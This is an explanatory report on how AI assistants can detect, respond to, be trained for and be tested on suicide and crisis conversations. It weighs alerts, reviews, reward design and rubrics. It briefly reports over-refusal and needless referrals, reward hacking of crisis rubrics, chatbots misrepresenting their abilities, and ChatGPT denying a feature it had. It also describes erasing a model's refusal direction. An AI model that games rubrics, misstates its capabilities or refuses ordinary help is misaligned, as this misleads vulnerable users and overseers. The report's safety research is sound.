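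Termination can't be the best choice with the costs in the table, because the script has a lower cost both in a real crisis and on a false alarm. At *p* = 32%, termination would become the best choice if the cost of closing the chat on someone in danger fell from 70 to below about 27 and the assistant were unsound more than a third of the time. A cost that low might be realistic if people usually turned to somebody else when a chat closed, but nobody has shown that they do. At *p* = 4.5%, termination would not be the best choice even if that cost were zero, because false alarms alone would give it an average cost of 9.6.

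### Why review comes before an alert

Compared with restricted mode alone, alerting a relative saves 15 in a real crisis and adds 24 on a false alarm. By the reasoning that set Cerebral's review threshold, the alert pays when *p* is above 24/39, or about 0.62. More generally, if an alert saves *B* in a real crisis and adds *F* on a false alarm, it pays when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves a similar rule for software that must either act or pass a case to a person. It also proves that the expected loss rises when the software's estimate of its own accuracy is too high or too low. A monitor's score of 0.62 therefore doesn't justify waking the student's mother unless the company has checked that about 62% of alarms with that score are true.

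A human reviewer can check whether the alarm is real before the company alerts relatives. If reviewers never made mistakes, the company would alert relatives only in real crises, and a review would save 15*p* compared with restricted mode alone. That is 4.8 per alarm at 32% but only 0.7 at 4.5%, so review is a better use of staff for strong alarms than for weak ones. The actual savings would be smaller because reviewers make mistakes, reviews take time, and users lose some privacy.

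Asking the student directly takes less effort. Suppose 70% of people at risk would answer yes, as would 2% of everyone else. If the chance of a real crisis starts at 4.5%, a yes would raise it to about 62% and a no would lower it to about 1.4%. These percentages are also invented, but they show how one question can turn a weak alarm into a reason for review, and why a no should not end all caution.

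Health economists have done a version of this calculation with real costs. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an analysis of American primary care in which a safety plan with phone calls was worth offering if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the threshold was 1.7%. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues on similar grounds that a prediction with a low positive predictive value can still be useful if the benefit to the people at risk outweighs the cost of treating the others.

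### Rounding up or asking first

Some designs treat uncertain cases as the more serious of the possibilities. The rules in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) treat an uncertain crisis signal as a real one, and any crisis signal overrides the grades for distress and impairment. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) includes a prompt that tells Google's Gemini to pick the higher of two neighbouring severity levels when in doubt.

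Areias and colleagues' system instead asks for clarification of ambiguous statements, such as hopeless remarks or figures of speech, before deciding whether to escalate. Under their scoring guide, treating a weak signal as a confirmed risk without asking is over-escalation.

A program that grades a single message can't ask questions, so caution is a sensible default. An assistant in a live conversation can ask, and it can take small precautions while it waits for the answer. It makes sense to assume the worst when deciding whether to show a banner or decline to write a letter, but not when deciding whether to telephone someone's mother.

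### What companies agree on

The nonprofit Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, brought more than 50 people together at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026 to discuss suicide prevention. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a paper written for the workshop, compared the public policies of six companies as of that February. Most of them agreed on giving users access to crisis resources. DeepSeek, the exception, had no public policy on the subject.

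The companies differed on whether the assistant should say anything beyond a referral. OpenAI's policy called for empathy and grounding exercises along with referrals. If a message was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's policy had Gemini redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Meta offered developers a safety model and let them decide whether to block replies or show banners.

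According to Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, workshop participants discussed whether a chatbot should actively continue a conversation with someone in crisis and whether it should do more than link to a crisis line. They agreed that companies should stop measuring their systems only against their own standards. They also considered the warm handoff to a person largely unsolved. At the time, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that directly brought in a person for someone at risk of suicide. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact three months later.

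Saltz and Leibowicz lean towards continuing the conversation. They warn that cutting it off may itself be harmful, and that ending it with a crisis number is not necessarily adequate support by clinical standards. Their glossary includes *stepped care*, which means starting with the least intensive response that works and doing more only as needed.

### A ladder of responses

Several clinicians have proposed grading responses in this way. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who commented on Trusted Contact, says in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025) that a chatbot should first find out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. The greater the distress, the more firmly it should direct the person towards human contact. In an acute crisis, it could offer to connect them with 988 and suggest ways to lower their stress while they are on the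 line.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, base their proposal on programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to help people in crisis. A chatbot would ask about risk, respond in proportion to it and stay supportive before and during a referral. It could also help someone rehearse a call to a crisis line. Several of the paper's authors work or have worked for Microsoft, and two work for a company that sells suicide-prevention training.

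*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes a treatment system that aims to sort people into three levels: those who may be in a suicidal crisis within hours, those whose risk is high enough to alert a clinician or a supporter named in their safety plan, and those who need no extra action.

For a general-purpose assistant, these proposals and crisis-line practice suggest a ladder like this:

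| What the system knows | What it does | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood, with no sign of suicidal thoughts | Gives ordinary help and asks how the person is coping | Banners and restrictions |
| An ambiguous remark or a weak alarm | Asks directly about suicide, shows a banner and declines risky requests | Human review and alerts |
| The person confirms suicidal thoughts but no intent | Stays in restricted mode, starts a safety plan and helps them contact someone | Alerts the person has not agreed to |
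| Intent, a plan or preparation | Urges contact with a crisis line or someone nearby now, asks about means and requests human review | An alert to the chosen contact, until a reviewer confirms the concern |
| An injury or an attempt under way | Urges the person to call emergency services, keeps messages short and stays in the conversation | Anything that can wait, including the safety plan |

Nobody has tested this ladder as a whole. Each step combines several behaviours, and the banner can stay on the screen throughout. If the assistant produces an unsafe reply at any step, the company can block the reply, show a scripted message instead and have a safer model continue. Ending the conversation would be a last resort, for when the assistant keeps producing harmful replies and no safer model is available.

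The student's first remark is ambiguous. If they then say they are thinking of suicide and have begun the letter, that counts as preparation on the Columbia scale, so the assistant should respond more urgently and request a review.

The system also needs to detect a problem that lasts for days. Kim (2026), in *SLIP & ETHICS*, describes a Korean journaling app that responds to an entry with a gentle check-in, crisis resources or not at all. If entries prompt at least a check-in three days in a row, the app gives crisis resources, even if no single entry would have prompted them. A similar rule could identify a student who returns every night with the same despair.

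### When the user is a child

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues at Crisis Text Line reviewed the research on users under 18 in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026). They write that children often disclose risk indirectly and a little at a time, which chatbots handle poorly. In one test they describe, a chatbot gave harmful answers 44% of the time to researchers posing as a 13-year-old. If *q* were that high for children, the script would be better than restricted mode at *p* = 32%. The figure may be out of date, because newer models respond much better to explicit statements.

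There is also a case for stricter limits on what the assistant will discuss. The Jed Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, wants AI systems to refuse role-play and hypothetical questions about methods of self-harm, and to redirect young people to real-world help every time. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* also calls for a warm handoff to crisis services. These rules would restrict a teenage novelist more than an adult one, but that seems acceptable if the assistant is less reliable with children. Kaveladze and colleagues, whose proposal is for adults and older adolescents, also want tighter safeguards for younger children.

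Alerting a parent is harder to judge. A parent can often do more to help than an adult user's friend can, so *B* is larger and an alert is justified at a lower *p*. But Zuromski and colleagues point out that involving a parent may be dangerous, and research has not established how to recognise such cases. If the parent is the source of the danger, *B* may be negative, and then an alert is not justified even if the alarm is certain to be correct. A reviewer should look for signs that the parent is a danger before contacting anyone, and a teenager should be able to name another trusted adult in advance.

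### Psychosis and mania

A person in a manic episode may feel wonderful, so a monitor that looks for despair may never fire. Kim tested the journaling app on 30 invented diary entries by someone whose mood rises and then crashes. For eight days the writer slept two to four hours a night, spent heavily and stopped taking medication. The app did not intervene on any of those days, and on one it labelled the writer's state "flow". It offered crisis resources only after the crash, when the writer no longer knew why they were alive.

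The app follows a rule against treating high energy as an illness, which protects people who are just absorbed in their work. Kim then added labels for grandiosity, impulsive spending and feeling energetic without sleep. With these labels, GPT-5 caught six of the eight days and raised no false alarms on ten entries by a healthy, enthusiastic writer. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, still caught none. This was a small test on invented diaries, but it suggests that the monitor needs to check for changes in sleep, spending and medication as well as sad language.

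The response should differ too. Stanford researchers ran tens of thousands of tests, studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found that chatbots can encourage delusions, so restricted mode should remove flattery and role-play first. The assistant can ask about sleep, decline to help with a reckless plan and suggest calling a doctor or relative. It should also keep its replies short, because a long, fascinating conversation may be helping to keep the person awake.

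### Danger to other people

When a user threatens someone else, the person in danger isn't in the conversation and can't agree to a risk or take precautions, so *B* is larger. *F* is larger too, because a mistaken report to the police can do serious harm. If a report prevented 100 units of harm in a real case and caused 50 in a false one, reporting would reduce expected harm when *p* was above 0.33, a lower threshold than the one for alerting a relative about suicide. These numbers are invented, and different ones could give a higher threshold.

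The uncertainty is also greater because people write about violence in fiction, in jokes and when angry, as the false alarms in the test by Areias and colleagues suggested. A trained reviewer should therefore read the conversation before anyone calls the police, but should review these cases first.

The assistant should refuse to help with an attack. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing also calls for the assistant to disengage, but someone who threatens others may also be suicidal, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker may have been. The assistant can refuse and still ask whether anyone, including the user, is in danger now.

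### A user who refuses all help

The student might reply, "I don't want to talk to anyone else." *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in September 2026 with 17 chatbots and 2,550 scripted conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

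Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

Persistence alone is a poor measure of care. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply during the refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2%. But chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could deepen the user's reliance on them. The chatbots responded somewhat to severity. On average, they kept giving referrals through 1.26 more refusals when users had stated an intent to die than when users had only wished to be dead. For users who had stated an intent to die, the odds of a new referral after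 the change of subject were also ten times as high.

Hardly any chatbot asked why the user was refusing. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what stood in the way. The test left out the banners and extra instructions that consumer apps may add, and a real person might have explained their refusal. Even so, asking for the reason seems more useful than repeating the phone number, as Koko's trial suggested.

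Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists, among the field's unsolved problems, users who would rather talk to the chatbot than to a person. Kaveladze and colleagues would let these users keep talking to the chatbot, but would have it explain that human support is more reliable and recommend emergency care when they need it, even if they object.

The assistant could accept the student's refusal for the moment and ask, "What worries you most about calling?" If the student is afraid of being overheard, it can suggest texting. If they say they have already hurt themselves, it should urge them to call emergency services, even if they have repeatedly refused.

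## How each behaviour can be built and trained

A company can build some of these responses as ordinary software, without changing the assistant. Others depend on what the model writes, which the company has to shape through instructions or training. Banners and scripts need the least training, and restricted mode needs the most.

### Rules for banners and scripts

If the monitor's score passes the threshold and the user has not seen the banner recently, the software looks up helplines for the user's country and displays them in a banner. Programmers can test every branch, and clinicians can read exactly what the user will see. A model trained to write the same message would sometimes get a helpline number wrong.

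The assistant needs a record of what is on the screen. Without one, it may deny that there is a banner when the student asks why a phone number has just appeared, much as ChatGPT denied having Trusted Contact. The software can prevent this by adding a line to the assistant's hidden instructions whenever it shows a banner.

### A tool for ending the chat

To end a conversation, the assistant needs a *tool*, a function the model calls by writing a command in a fixed format. Software outside the model reads the command and locks the conversation. The developer describes the tool and when to use it in the model's instructions.

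Anthropic has revised the conditions under which Claude can end a chat. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the system prompts (standing instructions that come before every conversation) of two Claude models. The Fable 5 prompt let Claude end a chat after a single warning if a user mistreated it. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions the tool for ending chats. When Willison asked about the tool, Claude described unpublished instructions to redirect the user several times, give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continues. Models are unreliable about the software around them, so this account may not be exact.

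The training should concentrate on when not to use the tool. Suppose the student insults Claude after it declines to write the goodbye letter. If the abusive users in the training data are never suicidal, the model may learn that insults are reason enough to end the conversation. The data should therefore include users who are both abusive and suicidal.

A company could enforce this in software without relying on training. From the moment the monitor fires until the risk has passed, the software could remove the conversation-ending tool from the model's instructions and ignore any attempt to call it. After a false alarm, Claude would have to stay in some abusive conversations. That works against Anthropic's original reason for the tool, which was to spare the model possible distress, but it seems much less harmful than locking out someone in danger.

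### Handoffs that the assistant describes truthfully

The company first has to connect the assistant to people who can help, whether a crisis line, a trusted contact or its own staff, because training cannot create that connection. Training can then stop the assistant from claiming connections it doesn't have. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found similar false claims in the chats of people who had come to harm. All 19 users it studied had received messages that misrepresented the chatbot's sentience or abilities.

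The simplest safeguard is a flat prohibition. In the protocol that Goel and colleagues wrote with clinicians, the assistant must never claim that it has contacted or will contact anyone, and must never promise confidentiality. This suits an assistant that cannot contact anyone, but it is too broad for a service that can alert a relative, because the student needs to know that an alert may go out.

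Such a service could keep a record of the handoff outside the model, marked "unavailable", "requested" or "accepted", and give the assistant the current status before each reply. The training data would repeat one conversation with only the status changed. With "requested", the assistant should say that the system has asked for a counsellor and nobody has answered yet. With "accepted", it can tell the student that someone is joining. Under this proposal, the model that grades replies during training must see the status too. Otherwise, it may reward the assistant for saying "A counsellor is on the way" when that is false, because it sounds reassuring.

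### Teaching the assistant a written policy

For restricted mode, the company has to influence the whole reply, and it usually starts with written guidance. OpenAI's guides, which it calls "taxonomies", describe the features of sensitive conversations and give the desired and undesired behaviour for each.

The quickest way to apply guidance is to put it in the system prompt, where a small edit can matter a great deal. According to one of Willison's automated summaries of changes to Claude's prompts, the Fable 5.1 prompt dropped the Fable 5 rules against thanking users for reaching out, inviting them to continue, or repeating that Claude was willing to talk. The summary describes these as rules against dependency, but they would also have discouraged Claude from telling the student "we can keep talking", the kind of invitation that therapists found missing from another model's replies.

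A more durable method is *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason over a written policy:

1. The company writes a policy for a category of conversation, such as self-harm.
2. It gives a reasoning model a user's message together with the policy, and instructs the model to consult the policy before answering.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
4. A second model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers.
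5. The company trains the assistant to produce the saved reasoning and answer from the user's message alone.

Because the policy is missing at the last step, the assistant has to learn its content. It can then apply the rules to cases that no example covers. For example, if the policy rules out writing farewell letters after a disclosure, the assistant could work out that translating one is ruled out too.

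The model in step 2 may be stronger than the one being trained. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses the method this way to pass safety reasoning from a larger model to a smaller one. It traces some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training back to the original smaller model. Even with a good policy and good examples, then, the training may not remove all of a model's earlier unsafe behaviour.

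### Rewarding helpfulness and safety together

After learning from examples, the model goes through *reinforcement learning*. It writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Safe-completion training differs from earlier methods mainly in how it calculates the score. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

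reward = *h* × *s*

An answer that fully complies with the policy has a safety score of 1 and a severe violation scores 0, with minor violations in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it serves the user's wellbeing through a clear explanation or a good alternative. With invented scores, four replies to the student might compare like this:

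| Reply to the request for a goodbye letter | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines in one sentence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines, but suggests some phrases for it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Declines, asks about suicide and offers help with waking a flatmate | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The formula strongly favours the last reply, as it should, but the other scores are less satisfactory. The one-sentence refusal scores barely higher than the letter, and would tie with it if the refusal's helpfulness were 0. The refusal even scores lower than the reply that helps a little with the letter. A company that considers the letter much worse than a cold refusal could subtract enough points for serious violations that those replies score below zero.

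Yuan and colleagues had people compare two models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. The models differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

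The remaining failures also tended to be milder. In a test on biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3, an older model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may not explain the whole difference.

The reward depends only on the prompt and the final answer. A reply can therefore earn the full reward even if the student reads it as a brush-off and closes the window. To train for what happens after the reply, a company has to simulate the rest of the conversation.

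### Scoring replies against a rubric

A single helpfulness score shows little about what the model did wrong. A *rubric* divides the judgement into specific items. In the student's case, these might include whether the assistant asked directly about suicide, whether the phone number it gave was right, and whether it wrote any part of the letter. A grader model marks each item, and the training software adds up the points.

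*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) applies this to interviews with new patients. Its reward includes penalties for serious mistakes:

| Mistake | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Missing a warning sign | 2.0 |
| Agreeing to an inappropriate relationship or a request outside its role | 2.0 |
| Ending the inquiry too early | 2.0 |
| Underestimating severity | 1.5 |
| Missing a critical question | 1.5 |

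Related mistakes often occur together, so only the largest penalty in each of two groups counts. A model that misses a warning sign and therefore underestimates the severity loses 2.0 points rather than 3.5.

Penalties alone could teach the assistant to refuse whenever it is unsure. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) counters this by rewarding compliance separately. When a prompt is sensitive but not harmful, a safe refusal earns 0.5 points and a safe answer earns 1.5. Under this scheme, the assistant would earn more by safely helping the novelist than by refusing.

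Models can also learn to satisfy the rubric without improving, which is called reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this in models trained on medical questions. A crisis rubric that gives one point for offering a helpline and another for asking about safety could produce an assistant that does both in every message, even after the student has explained why they won't call. The rubric needs items for the conversation as a whole, such as whether the assistant took account of the student's last answer.

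A grader can also be useful after training. In *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), one model writes each reply to a person seeking support, and another checks it against a scale for rating motivational interviewing, a counselling style. The second model either allows the reply or sends it back for revision. With simulated users, this made the replies more collaborative. However, each revision makes the student wait longer for a reply.

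### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI used several of these methods when it retrained ChatGPT's default model in 2025. It drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, or advised on the approach. OpenAI defined the possible harms, measured them, had outside experts review its definitions, retrained the model and adjusted the product, and then measured the harms again.

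| Area | Compliant replies, August version | Compliant replies, October version | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 42% |

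An automated grader produced the figures in the two compliance columns from deliberately difficult conversations. On suicide and self-harm, the share of non-compliant replies fell from 23% to 9%. This is a drop of about 61%, close to OpenAI's estimate for real use. OpenAI made other changes around the same time, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so training may not explain the whole improvement in real use.

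In a separate test, OpenAI checked only whether replies contained forbidden content. The share of replies with none rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions. About one in nine replies to these difficult requests for instructions still contained forbidden content.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also tested the model with a safeguard that gathers safety signals from several conversations. It moved the stricter rules for users under 18, including those on self-harm and emotional reliance, into the model's training.

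### When clinicians disagree about a good reply

The scores above measure agreement with OpenAI's taxonomies, and clinicians don't always agree with one another. When OpenAI's experts judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so the experts' agreement is only moderate.

A finer scale produced much less agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, from empathy to potential harm, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Values under 0.40 count as poor agreement.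 Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

Interviews with the three psychiatrists showed why their ratings differed. One first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third wanted the assistant to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 for boundaries, the third nearly always gave it 2. A model trained on the average of such scores, 3, would learn a standard that neither of them holds.

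Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and a low correlation can also arise when the replies are similar in quality. But more raters would not settle a disagreement about what an assistant should do. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement instead of averaging it away.

Clinicians seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians marked specific errors and qualities in a model's answers, and their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 on comparable scales. The answers were about psychiatric reasoning, so crisis replies may be harder to judge. Still, clinicians are more likely to agree on whether an assistant asked about suicide than on whether it showed enough empathy. The company must then decide openly which behaviours it wants, including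 whether the assistant should keep talking.

### What a warning does without instructions

When a monitor fires, it can pass the assistant a warning alone or a warning with instructions. Goel and colleagues tested a very similar setup in October 2026. They gave eight models about 3,250 social-media posts from three collections: Reddit posts from a forum about suicide, posts that people had labelled for self-harm, and posts from X. Each model answered every post under four conditions, with or without a label describing the risk and with or without a protocol written with clinicians. The researchers supplied the label and protocol in the prompt and gave the models no extra training.

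On Reddit, the label listed themes that a classifier had detected, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. These are the shares of replies to Reddit posts with at least one fault on the researchers' 29-item list:

| Model | Neither | Label only | Protocol only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
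| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The label made some models refuse less often but did not improve their replies. Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its faulty replies became more common. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-mini and Gemma also had significantly more faults with the label, and no model had significantly fewer. Results were mixed in the other two collections. Gemma did especially badly on X posts, where the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across the models, inaccurate information included irrelevant or untrustworthy resources and advice to escalate when the post did not call for it.

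The protocol alone significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash on the posts from X. With both the protocol and the label, faults fell in all 24.

The protocol has three levels. At the lowest level, the assistant helps with what the person asked and mentions suicide only if the post calls for it. At the middle level, it reflects what the person shared, asks directly about suicidal thoughts, and mentions 988. At the crisis level, it writes a "brief safety bridge to real human help" of at most about 150 words. The message expresses concern, gives emergency and crisis numbers, encourages the person to contact someone who can be physically present, and asks whether the person is safe.

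Some of the improvement may come from brevity, since a short reply with standard content has less room for mistakes. Nobody measured whether the replies helped anyone. The crisis instructions also prohibit coping exercises and problem-solving. That is sensible for a first reply to a stranger's post, but by the fifteenth turn it would prevent the assistant from helping the student plan what to say to a flatmate.

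A company should attach instructions to the alarm, because the label "Possible suicide risk" alone may make the assistant say more without making it safer.

### Why reducing refusals is not enough

Goel and colleagues also tested what happens without the *refusal direction* described earlier, the direction in a model's internal state that tracks refusal. If **h** is the model's state at some point and **d** is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they erased the direction like this:

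**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**

The product **h** · **d** measures how far the state points towards refusal. Subtracting that amount of **d** removes the refusal component and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Phi-4-mini refused 95% of ordinary harmful requests before the refusal direction was erased and only 12% afterward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share dropped from 87% to 2%. Erasing a random direction made almost no difference, so the refusal direction helps to cause refusals as well as predicting them. But erasing it for disclosures made faulty replies more common in five of six tests (two models on three collections). In the sixth, Llama on posts from X, the rate did not change.

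A second experiment tested more directly whether the clinicians' protocol improved replies by reducing refusals. The protocol shifted Phi-4-mini's internal state away from refusal, and the researchers measured and reversed that shift while leaving the protocol in the prompt. On Reddit posts, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but faulty replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. Without the protocol, 44.7% of replies were faulty. The protocol must therefore have improved the replies mainly in some other way. The result was less clear in Llama, where random shifts of the same size reduced refusals about as much.

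A company therefore needs to reward engagement and safety as separate targets. An assistant rewarded only for engagement may talk to the student at length and give bad advice, while one rewarded only for avoiding dangerous content can score perfectly by politely refusing.

### Training on the alarm itself

An assistant in restricted mode also has to learn how far to trust the monitor. OpenAI has published work on similar training. In May 2026, it described training ChatGPT to use safety summaries, which are notes about risk in earlier conversations. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when the system flags a user as high-risk, but OpenAI describes this as a defence against misuse. That training would be wrong for the student, who needs the assistant to refuse one thing and engage more with everything else.

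A fuller training set could contain four kinds of case. This is a proposal, based partly on methods that researchers have used for testing:

| Case | What the conversation contains | Reply to reward |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | A disclosure, followed by an alarm | Asks about suicide, declines risky requests and keeps talking |
| False alarm | A novelist's chapter, followed by an alarm | Makes at most a brief check, then helps with the chapter |
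| Late alarm | The assistant has already drafted part of a letter when the alarm arrives | Stops, acknowledges the change and asks about safety |
| Missed alarm | A disclosure with no alarm | Responds as it would to a true alarm |

Without the last case, the assistant might learn to assume a user is safe whenever the monitor hasn't fired, and would then miss the same at-risk users the monitor misses.

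The alarms should come at different points, perhaps at the second, fifteenth and eightieth turns. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to build such conversations. A model plays a user with a particular personality until a crisis script adapted to that user's way of speaking overrides it. Control conversations have no crisis. In some versions the user later returns to the subject, sometimes insisting without evidence that they are well, which tests whether the assistant simply accepts the claim.

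Pairs of nearly identical conversations would teach the assistant what should change its behaviour. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) splits each test scenario into versions that differ only in one thing the teenager does, such as how they respond to an offer of help. A training set could likewise include the student's conversation with and without the alarm, and the best reply would be almost the same in both.

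To train for late alarms, companies can start with conversations that have already gone wrong. Anthropic tests its models by having them take over conversations midway, including some of this kind. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in only 36% of that test, far less often than Opus 4.5. OpenAI uses long test conversations that include earlier models' undesired replies. Training on conversations like these seems promising, as long as the company keeps a separate set for testing. Simulated conversations would also avoid using people's real crises as training data.

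The proportion of true alarms in training also matters. Suppose half the alarms in training are true, but only 4.5% of those in real use are. The assistant then sees a conversation whose wording is five times as likely to come from a novelist as from someone in danger. The chance of real danger is about 17% at the training rate, but about 0.9% at the rate in real use. An assistant that had learned the training rate would be far too ready to recommend an alert. The company could include more false alarms in training, or tell the assistant how often alarms of that strength turn out to be true.

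### When training makes the assistant too cautious

An assistant trained mostly on emergencies may start to see them where there are none. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI that supports family caregivers, warns that sending people to 988 when they are only venting erodes their trust. It also describes how, over long relationships, some models react less and less to repeated distress, while others come to react to a familiar phrase whatever its meaning.

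Caution can spread to other subjects because different kinds of refusal share some internal mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, so describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Training a model to refuse self-harm instructions more strongly might therefore also lead it to refuse more disclosures. A company can check whether this happens by measuring refusals of both instructions and disclosures before and after training.

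More pushback has benefits. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to disagree with users more readily than Opus 4.5. When the models took over older conversations in which Claude may have been flattering or too agreeable, Haiku changed course appropriately in 37% of them and Opus in 10%. But Anthropic found that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. With the student, the assistant should challenge the belief that everyone would be better off without them, but it doesn't need to challenge their account of a bad term.

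The training data should include many conversations with people who are grieving, exhausted or furious about an exam but show no sign of suicidal thoughts. In most of these, the assistant should listen and help, and the rubric should deduct points for an unnecessary helpline number just as it does for a missing one.

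## How each behaviour can be tested

A company can learn something in advance about how its assistant will respond to a student who asks for a goodbye letter at 2:10 a.m. by having a simulated student make the same request and recording what happens. Knowing that the assistant was trained on alarms and clinicians' rubrics may not be enough to predict its response.

The test has to detect both harm, such as a finished letter, and needless refusal, which would hold up the novelist and could leave the student with nobody to talk to. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance published in 2026 alongside a $5 million grant programme, advises researchers to measure both.

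Failures after the alarm are easier to miss, because many tests end after one reply. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk. If it were equally reliable on each of 20 replies, and its errors were independent, the chance of a conversation without any error would be:

0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75

One conversation in four would then contain an inappropriate reply. The real share could be lower because errors tend to cluster, or higher because safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

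Tests also need enough conversations to catch rare failures. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct scenarios for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. Passing 100 scenarios in a row is weak evidence that serious failures are rare, because an assistant that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. By OpenAI's 2025 figures, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and a 3% failure rate would affect about 36,000 of them.

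### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

The simplest tests send the model one message and grade the reply. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) took 2,046 messages from public datasets and sent each message to five models three times. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, panic, violent thoughts, drug use and risk-taking. A language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

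GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-v3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them noticeably more often. All five handled indirect signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic answers. The researchers' examples of suicidal thinking include wondering whether everyone would be better off without you, which is almost exactly what the student wrote. But the models saw each message alone, so the study can't show how 14 earlier turns about coursework would have affected their replies.

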